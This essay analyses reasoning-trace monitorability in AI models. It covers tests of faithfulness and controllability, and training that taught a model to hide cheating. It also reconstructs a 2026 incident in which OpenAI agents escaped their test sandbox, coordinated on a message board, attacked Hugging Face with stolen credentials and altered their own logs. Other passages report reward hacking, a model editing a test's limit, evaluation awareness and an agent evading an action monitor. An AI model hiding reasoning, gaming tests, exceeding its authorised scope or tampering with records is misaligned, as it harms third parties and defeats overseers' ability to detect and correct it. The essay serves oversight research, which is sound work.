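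DeepSeek-R1 had the highest combined score, at 78.3%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 68.8%. The reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 67.3%, compared with 42.2% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger non-reasoning model from the same company. Scores were lowest on the hardest set of questions. This is surprising if hard problems force models to write more down, but the lists of necessary factors may be less reliable for questions that were hard for the models that wrote the lists.

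Meek and colleagues also included cases in which the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue, and these made up 67–76% of the total. Many of these traces also contained no mention of the cue, but it seems harsh to count them as unfaithful when the cue may have had no effect.

Some harmless omissions also lower a trace's verbosity score. A trace that skips 2 × 2 = 4 could score lower, although any competent monitor can supply the step. Guan and colleagues would not count that omission as a problem.

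Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a similar check in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A model rates each trace for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). The leading models they tested did well on both.

The original loan trace would probably do well on these measures too. It gives the income, the debt payments, the 41% and the policy, everything a person needs to justify a refusal. The remark about hospital appointments isn't on the list because nobody needs it to assess a loan. A developer can therefore use verbosity and coverage to check whether its models are starting to write down less of their reasoning, but not to detect a reason that shouldn't have been there. Emmons and colleagues recommend their method to complement,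 not replace, tests with models that try to evade monitoring.

### Do the tests measure misconduct?

In August 2026, outside researchers who had worked with OpenAI's released tests argued that the field still lacks a good measure of monitorability. Their broadest objection was that only the outcome-property tests check for harmful behaviour. Intervention tests measure how well a model reports what influenced it, and process tests measure how fully it writes out its steps. A model could do well on both kinds of test when solving school mathematics and still reveal nothing when it deceives someone.

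Excluding weak hints also left very little data. For three small models, on average about a fifth of the questions from the AIME competition were usable, and no more than 5% of those from another set of mathematics problems. The usable questions differed between models, so two models' scores on the same test were based on different questions. Stronger hints would leave more questions, but a hint that works well on one model may have little effect on another.

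The outcome-property tests have a different problem, which is that they can misjudge what counts as cheating. One of them gives a model programming tasks that are supposed to be impossible, for instance because the program must be far shorter than a reference solution, and assumes that the model cheated if its program passes every check. In one case, the reference solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid program of 93 characters, so the test would have marked a monitor wrong for correctly reporting no cheating.

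A stricter limit of 20 characters created another difficulty. The same model decided that the limit must be a typo, changed it to 2,000 in the test file and wrote a working program. The critics leaned towards calling this cheating but thought it debatable, especially since the model had no way to ask. When they counted only runs without a good excuse as cheating, the monitor's score on the length-limit tasks rose by about 17 percentage points, although the traces and the monitor were the same.

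The critics still considered the tests a valuable step. OpenAI had already warned in 2025 that its tests might be unrealistic, that models might recognise them as tests, and that each one covers only one aspect of reasoning. The disputed labels seriously weaken any exact estimate of how often a monitor catches cheating. They matter less for the finding that traces reveal more than actions, which held across nearly all settings, including many that didn't involve impossible tasks.

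Comparisons over time are harder to defend. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared twelve models and found that the link between monitorability and a model's ability to control its trace varied from test to test, so an average across tests can hide opposite results. Scores also depend on the monitor. If a company upgrades its monitor along with its agent, it could report a steady score while the agent's traces become less informative.

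The critics want tests built from real incidents in which investigators have already established what the agent did. AI companies probably have many such cases but have commercial reasons not to publish them. The need for these tests will grow if models misbehave less often in artificial ones, because monitors will then have fewer examples to catch. OpenAI's answer is to rely more on tests of ordinary reasoning, but it says how well those predict failures in real use is an open question.

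## How training and architecture change what models write

Developers can also use a monitor during training, lowering the model's reward when the monitor flags misconduct. The model should then learn to stop cheating. OpenAI tried this in 2025, and the result still influences how companies treat traces.

### What happens when training penalises an admission

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reasoning model learned to cheat on programming tasks when it was rewarded for code that passed a set of automatic tests. Flaws in the set-up let the model pass without solving the problem, for instance by ending the program before all the tests had run. The model often wrote in its trace that it would use these shortcuts. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored it and caught 95% of the cheating when it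 could read the trace and 60% when it saw only the actions.

The researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in its trace. After enough of this training, the model stopped writing down such intentions but still cheated in a significant share of its runs.

For example, suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a task it can rarely solve honestly, and any attempt the monitor flags gets no reward.

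| What the model does | Attempts | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheats and mentions it in the trace | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, only four attempts earn a reward. Under the scoring method that DeepSeek used for R1, each of those four counts about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. The unmentioned cheats get the same boost as the honest solutions because both earn the same reward.

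The penalty removes some cheating. Without it, two of the ten rewarded attempts are honest solutions; with it, two of the four are. This fits another of Baker and colleagues' findings, that a small amount of such training made the model more capable and better behaved. But on a task the model can't solve honestly, only unmentioned cheating still earns a reward, so further training makes it more common.

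This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Ending a program early takes little reasoning, so the model can do it just as well without mentioning it in the trace. The alarms then stop, which looks like success to the developer. Baker and colleagues recommended against putting strong training pressure on the trace, even if that means tolerating some cheating that the penalty would have removed.

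### Grading traces by accident

A company can adopt that rule and still break it by mistake. If the program that scores an attempt receives the whole transcript instead of only the result, it may reward a trace for sounding well behaved. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded traces while training some of its models. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have made the models substantially harder to monitor.

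*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed with that conclusion. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. Reading more traces cannot easily remove the remaining doubt, because once admissions of misbehavior disappear from a model's traces, the traces look just like those of a model that did not misbehave. Researchers need cases in which they know from other evidence that the model misbehaved.

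OpenAI's policy is not to apply training pressure "directly" to the traces of its leading models, but rewarding a good answer also reinforces the trace that came before it. Anthropic did not apply its character training to Claude 3.7's reasoning, while DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its trace in one language. Rewarding a model for using one language gives it much less reason to hide cheating than penalizing it for mentioning cheating, but both change the text that an investigator later reads.

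### Whether a model can choose what to write

Even without such training, a trace is less trustworthy if the model can control what goes into it. Researchers call this ability controllability and measure it as the share of traces in which a model follows an instruction about the trace itself.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, by Lee, He and colleagues working with OpenAI, reports the main test of whether models can control how they write their reasoning. The researchers added an instruction to each of more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks. A model might have to reason in lowercase letters, add a given word to every sentence, or work on a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed these instructions in 2.7% of its reasoning traces, compared with 61.9% of its final answers when the instructions applied to those instead.

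In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 models. The leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on controlling their chains of thought. They often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it, so they had evidently understood the instruction.

Larger models were somewhat more controllable, but all models became less controllable when they reasoned for longer, partly because they had more chances to make a mistake. A model with a 2% chance of a mistake in each sentence will get through 20 sentences without one about 67% of the time, but through 200 less than 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce controllability. The score of one small open model, a version of OLMo-3, fell by more than a factor of ten during this training.

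Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. The researchers also used software to search for prompts that would raise the scores further, but those prompts worked poorly on new kinds of instruction.

OpenAI considered the low scores good news for monitoring, but didn't know why they were low or whether they would stay low. The test is also only a proxy for the real danger, which is a model hiding a goal of its own. It measures whether a model obeys a user's request about its trace. OpenAI described the test as an early warning and promised to publish results for future models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

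The warning came within six months, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September. In a comparison of traces of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In its own test before the release, UK AISI found a rise from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. Control still weakened when the reasoning was long.

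Two of OpenAI's examples show why a high score can mean different things. In one, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. Astra did so throughout, but any monitor could still read the calculation in its trace. In the other, the models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. A monitor would learn nothing from that trace, but the model only had to recall a name.

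OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. The company therefore thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the earlier finding. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not grade the traces to any significant extent, and quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the increase. As controllability increased, so did Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that relies less on its trace may have more freedom in what it writes there, which could explain the increase, but the correlation doesn't establish this.

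### How much a model can solve without writing

A model's inability to hide the reasoning it has to write is less reassuring the more the model can do without writing any reasoning. Researchers measure this unwritten reasoning by giving a model problems and requiring an immediate answer. They report how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time.

A common way to calculate this is to fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

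chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here, *t* is the time a person needs for a problem, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the success rate falls as problems get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem. With *h* at 30 minutes and *k* at 1.26, a model would solve 80% of ten-minute problems and 20% of ninety-minute ones. These times are how long a person would need, and the model may answer in seconds.

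UK AISI tested Astra on competition mathematics in September and published a wider comparison in December. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes that comparison in terms of how long a strong competition student would take. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks, including puzzles and questions about cause and effect.

| Estimate | Astra | Earlier models |
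|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, September 2026 | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | About 40 minutes | At most about 6 minutes |
| Broader set of tasks | Probably 15–40 minutes | Not compared here |

The exact figure for Astra is uncertain. UK AISI had little time for its September test and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. Astra solved nearly everything in the broader set, so the researchers had too few hard tasks left to find its limit. Their full range runs from 8 minutes to an hour. But all three estimates suggest a large jump. The group behind the broader test had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

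These are still mostly mathematics problems and puzzles. We can't infer from them how long a cyberattack Astra could plan without notes, and half an hour of mathematics may be harder or easier for a network than half an hour of office work. OpenAI has no plans to let customers turn Astra's reasoning off. But even with reasoning on, Astra sometimes writes very little, and it does so more often than Sol.

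### Repeating layers inside the network

Some of the jump may come from how OpenAI built Astra. An ordinary transformer can return information to an earlier layer only by writing it out as tokens. A looped transformer, also said to have recurrent depth, sends the output of some layers back through the same layers before it produces the next token.

Suppose a network has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 of them three times. Each token then gets the equivalent of 100 layers of computation:

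40 + (3 × 20) = 100

Repeating the same layers adds no parameters to the network, so a company can get better performance from a smaller and cheaper model. But the intermediate results of each loop are lists of numbers, which leave no text for a monitor to read.

This weakens the argument by Korbak and colleagues that a transformer must write down its reasoning on hard tasks, but how much depends on the number of loops. A network that always makes three passes can still do only a limited number of dependent steps internally, so it will have to write when a task needs more. If a network could loop without limit, it might never need to write.

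After a press report in September 2026 that Astra used recurrent depth, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring traces. According to Hashim, Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and his answer did not fully satisfy the critics.

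Pachocki's figure is some reassurance that Astra still needs text. But it is a comparison with a model from 2023 and doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol. It is also a limit on depth, which is only one influence on what a model can do in a single step. UK AISI's estimate for Astra is more than eight times its estimate for Sol, so a modest limit on depth doesn't ensure that unwritten reasoning increases only slightly.

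*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found much higher scores on tasks that require several dependent steps, such as looking up one item to find the next. One would expect this from a deeper network, but better training could produce the same pattern, and outsiders can't distinguish the two explanations without knowing more about the design.

Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that several critics feared OpenAI had made the technique respectable and that competitors would take it further, which worried them more than Astra itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on traces to reconstruct an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July.

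I find no good answer to this worry in Pachocki's figure, which describes one model.

A company can add more loops to its next model without outsiders noticing, and it will be tempted to if they make the model cheaper to run. Pachocki's better argument is that monitoring may become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture. If so, avoiding recurrent depth would only slow the decline in monitoring. The Stack reports that shortly before OpenAI announced Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

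### What changed in Astra's traces

OpenAI said at the release that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. In its usual monitoring tests, which did not ask Astra to hide anything, monitors that read only the trace did worse with Astra at most trace lengths, and monitors that could see everything generally did worse too.

The main reason was that Astra's traces at the medium reasoning setting were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. On several tests, including one with impossible programming tasks, most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. A company could therefore recover some of the lost information by making the model reason for longer, at a higher cost.

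On two tests, longer traces didn't close the gap. One involved destructive actions, and the other asked health questions to which the researchers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's traces gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion. The loan agent did the same when it cited the applicant's debts to justify its refusal.

Astra's final answers to the health questions mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. This was one reason monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol. In Young's experiments, traces had revealed far more than answers, but an investigator with a newer model shouldn't assume that the trace will always reveal more than the answer.

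The wording also changed on the impossible programming tasks. Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary reorganisation of code. OpenAI does not think this necessarily shows deliberate concealment. But a monitor that looks for an open admission, or a person who searches a log for words like "hack", could miss these workarounds.

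UK AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, though it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. The institute also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less readable later in long tasks, which is often the part investigators most need.

On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing from what the institute received through the ordinary customer service. A customer relying on summaries would have had large gaps in its log, even if every summary it received was accurate.

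OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal programming tasks. That is encouraging, but a model that is harder to monitor could also get fewer flags because the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

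OpenAI has some grounds for its confidence, since it found that a monitor can often catch highly destructive actions without the trace. Actions are much less useful when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a failed attempt looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or chose not to. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour in training carries over to other situations. It has promised to explain its approach later.

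### Why OpenAI expects the decline to continue

OpenAI warned in 2025 that monitorability might be fragile as training, data and scale changed. Its November 2026 study looked at which changes affect its two indirect measures, controllability and unwritten reasoning.

Unwritten reasoning improved as the base model's perplexity fell. A base model is one that has finished pretraining but not the later stages, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gave the actual tokens in a passage probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

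perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/n)

For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

This finding is harder to act on than the one from Baker and colleagues. A developer can stop penalising traces, but could avoid this effect altogether only by no longer making better base models, because pretraining is meant to lower perplexity.

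OpenAI also found that some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning. This qualifies the September remark by Pachocki, one of the study's authors, that the coming difficulties would not depend on architecture. His remark can still be partly right, since better pretraining would cause trouble even if the architecture stayed the same.

Controllability could rise with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models, but the small OLMo model became less controllable during reinforcement learning. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model or on what the training rewards. Training on model-generated text is a particular concern for traces because it lets companies change how a model writes out its reasoning without scoring the trace.

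OpenAI bases its prediction of a further decline on these results. It called both measures imperfect, and one limitation is that a model able to leave something out of its trace may never do so. Still, the company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this problem, and Astra's results on the more direct tests agree with these.

### What outside testers can still see

UK AISI had expected something similar. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), the institute interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. The report examined several sources of evidence about a model, including its behaviour, reasoning trace, internal activity and how it stores memories. It concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes effectively.

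The December results fit that forecast. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out a topic when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. But as 凤凰网科技 notes, the institute did not measure how often models do this unprompted in ordinary use. Nor had it tested in September whether Astra escapes monitors during long tasks with tools.

The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. Their reasoning may raise the possibility of a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting.

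Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not strong evidence about its alignment, partly because the model so often recognised the test. Researchers know that it recognised the test only because it wrote this down. If a later model mentions tests less often, they will have to find out whether it notices them less often or just doesn't write it down.

Action records cannot fully replace traces either. In a simulation with weak safeguards, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave its restricted environment succeeded without alerting a monitor that read only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version had its safety protections switched off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

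*Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on, apart from any legal duty to tell regulators. It also recommends designing systems that stay open to inspection and investing in other methods in case traces become less useful. OpenAI is exploring monitors that read a model's internal activity and training models to confess. Neither would recover an older model's reasons for a past decision if its trace left them out.

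## What reasoning logs showed after the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and investigators later used the agents' raw traces to find out why. The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a security test in which each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied instead on keeping the agents away from the internet and from one another.

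The agents got past both barriers. They discovered that they could leave messages for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages, and some of them reached the internet through it. About 1,200 agents used the service as a message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They used login credentials they had found exposed online, along with flaws in the company's systems, to reach private datasets, internal credentials and source code.

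Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible to solve. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

### The material and how complete it was

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, at OpenAI's invitation. They used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, many of them millions of tokens long.

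On its first two visits, the team had only some of this material, at most 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

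For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to collect nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the board. The team repeated its test on 100 random messages, tracing 93 to the exact action that sent them and another six to a particular agent. METR concludes that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. That is slightly optimistic, since one untraced message in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 95%, but the collection was clearly far better than the earlier one. The team did not learn that agents had altered some of the records until it had this larger collection.

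### What the traces added to the actions

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held back from using this method because they believed the scoring system would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Judging by actions alone, the attack looks like an attempt to steal answers, because the agents searched for and downloaded private datasets related to security tests.

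The investigators had AI reviewers label the reasons in the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
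| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The reviewers picked one main motive per agent. They judged that about 60% of the agents wanted to understand the scoring system and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate.

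The labels also cover only the reasons that the agents wrote down, and the hint experiments showed that models can omit a reason or make one up. In this case, other evidence supports the labels. In the two days before the attack, most of the activity on the board was about fooling the scoring system. Some agents also acted on their stated wish to help by risking or ending their own runs in experiments that could benefit only the others. These checks were possible because the agents wrote to each other. The loan agent worked alone and left no messages to compare with its trace.

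The traces also helped the investigators interpret the messages, many of which were strings of abbreviations that meant little to an outsider. Once the investigators could match a message to its sender and readers, they could look in the traces for what the sender was trying to do and how the readers reacted.

Agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR checked for this in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can't tell how many of the 700 agents knew they were exceeding their task. A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset. A search of all the transcripts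 found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them tried to.

A record of actions alone would not show whether an agent thought an attack was allowed or knew it wasn't. This matters to developers because clearer instructions might stop an agent that misunderstood the rules, but probably not one that knowingly broke them.

### Why the agents left their reasoning undisguised

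At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, almost always to get past the scoring system. But a search found no agents that planned to disguise their reasoning. This is odd, because a scoring system that could read the whole transcript would also have seen their plans to deceive it.

METR isn't sure why and offers only guesses, which nobody has tested. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their traces, so the agents may have known this or may have learned in training not to worry about a grader reading their reasoning. They might also have picked up the idea from the research paper on ExploitGym or from general knowledge of how such scoring works.

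The agents may also have had limited ability to disguise their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, often failed to follow instructions about its own trace. But that wouldn't explain why the investigators found no sign that agents had tried. The search also relied on agents writing about a plan to disguise their reasoning, so it could have missed an agent that did so without mentioning it.

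The result is encouraging for using traces as evidence, but it comes from agents whose reasoning showed concern about an automatic grader. They often wrote about getting past automated security checks and very rarely about hiding from people. Agents might behave differently if they expected a person to read their reasoning.

### Gaps and false entries

Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended early, and others lost recent history when the agent's computing environment reset. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

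The logs also didn't record when each action happened, which made it hard to establish who knew what, and when. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. In about 139,000 cases where they could check an estimate, half were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. These checks mostly covered stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger. A developer could avoid this problem by recording the time of every action.

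Agents had altered parts of the action record in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed several cases that the investigators found by other means, and they can't rule out subtler changes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which predates the attack, lists 44 cases of agents acting against a user's intention, and in none of them did the agent effectively erase evidence from its transcript or other logs. The July agents don't seem to have erased past entries either, but even small alterations are a reason for caution.

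OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators, who had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, found the alterations in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read another copy, but neither report explains the discrepancy. METR's account of the transcripts themselves is stronger, because it identified at least 96 that agents had altered.

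An auditor would normally use the action record to check the reasoning trace. In these cases, the trace also helped check the action record, because agents wrote openly about their tests. A company that kept only the action record, perhaps to store less private information, would make false entries in it harder to find.

### AI reviewers that adopted the agents' point of view

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made some ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

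More subtly, the reviewers often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The reviewer's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewer to recheck the case, it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

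METR therefore warns that its anecdotes may be too charitable to the agents and may exaggerate how well they worked together. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol, so the model was partly reviewing its own conduct. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI. The counts of motives are therefore best read as rough estimates. The quoted passages are firmer evidence of what particular agents wrote, though the reviewers usually chose which passages the investigators saw.

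### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the period the investigation could cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the outside investigators. The questions left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The logs could therefore show what the agents were trying to do, but the investigators could not examine why OpenAI's models had come to behave this way.

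OpenAI reviewed the traces from one training run and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply as training went on. This useful result depended on stored traces, but METR did not check it.

The investigators' private report contained more than 100 raw excerpts from traces. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty to protect its intellectual property. Some of the others appear as paraphrases, which readers cannot check against the originals. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about the text, though it stands by its findings.

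The investigators also could not run the main model again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. This was a sensible precaution for a research model that the company never meant to release, but it prevented the investigators from testing a reason the agents gave by rerunning them without the suspected cause.

In a later OpenAI test based on ExploitGym, the instructions and software from the company's commercial products cut the rate at which models compromised outside systems by more than a factor of 100. This preliminary result suggests that the set-up had a large effect, which nobody could have measured by reading traces.

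### Was anyone reading the traces at the time?

The agents discussed their plans openly for days, so a monitor reading their traces should have had plenty to flag. But OpenAI says its trace monitoring had focused more on its staff's use of coding agents than on research work such as this test. In its report, OpenAI mentions no alarm from a trace monitor during the attack.

OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and a day later the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

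OpenAI says its current trace monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents set up their board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. But OpenAI revised and expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the current monitor raises. With tens of thousands of agents in the test, even a low false-alarm rate could produce so many alerts that the team would miss a real one.

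Someone would also have had to act on an alert. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and OpenAI's staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its security tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how important the message board was.

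Traces would have given the staff clearer evidence of what the agents intended, which might have changed the decision in June. OpenAI has also changed its rules for responding to alarms. For the most serious ones, staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### What Hugging Face's own records showed

Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The AI agents used for this analysis put the events in order, identified the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Willison (2026) called the technical timeline Hugging Face published in late July "extremely detailed", and Forlini noted that it contained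 code and system evidence that OpenAI's report lacked.

But the company could not tell who had attacked it or why. It recognised the work of autonomous agents, but wrongly suspected that they ran on either a commercial model that someone had tricked past its safeguards or an unrestricted open one.

The two companies solved this by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

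| Record | Held by | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw traces | OpenAI | Stated reasons and awareness of limits | Reasons may be missing or false |
| Agents' action records | OpenAI | What each agent did | Gaps and some altered entries |
| Message board | OpenAI | How the agents coordinated | Agents gained control of the service that stored it |
| Server logs | Hugging Face | What happened in its systems | No identity or motive |

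Hugging Face also had trouble finding a model to read its log. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not tell whether attack data came from an investigator or an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. METR's team ran into similar filters, which OpenAI then turned off. An organisation that plans to rely on AI to read its logs after an attack should arrange access in advance to a model that will do so.

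### What separate, tamper-evident records add

Where a company keeps its records matters because agents may be able to alter them. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the message board but found no case in which they succeeded. However, the agents had gained administrator access to the service by 13 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out.

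A tamper-evident log makes later changes easy to detect. In a common design, the software calculates a fingerprint for each entry, which is a short code that depends on the entry's text and on the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint 40 = H(entry 40, fingerprint 39)

H is a public formula that gives a completely different code if even one letter changes. If someone rewrites entry 40 in a log of 100 entries, fingerprint 40 no longer matches, and recalculating it changes every later fingerprint, including fingerprint 100. An outside body that received the original fingerprint 100 when the run ended can then see that the log has changed.

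An outside copy of the fingerprints is essential because anyone with full control of the log, including the company itself, could change the log and recalculate them. OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted. They noticed nothing to suggest otherwise, but they had to rely on that assurance, which an outside copy would have let them check.

These fingerprints can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. To catch a false entry, an investigator needs a second record from a system the agent doesn't control. If a transcript showed an agent running a harmless test while Hugging Face's server recorded a download by the same agent, at least one of the records would be wrong.

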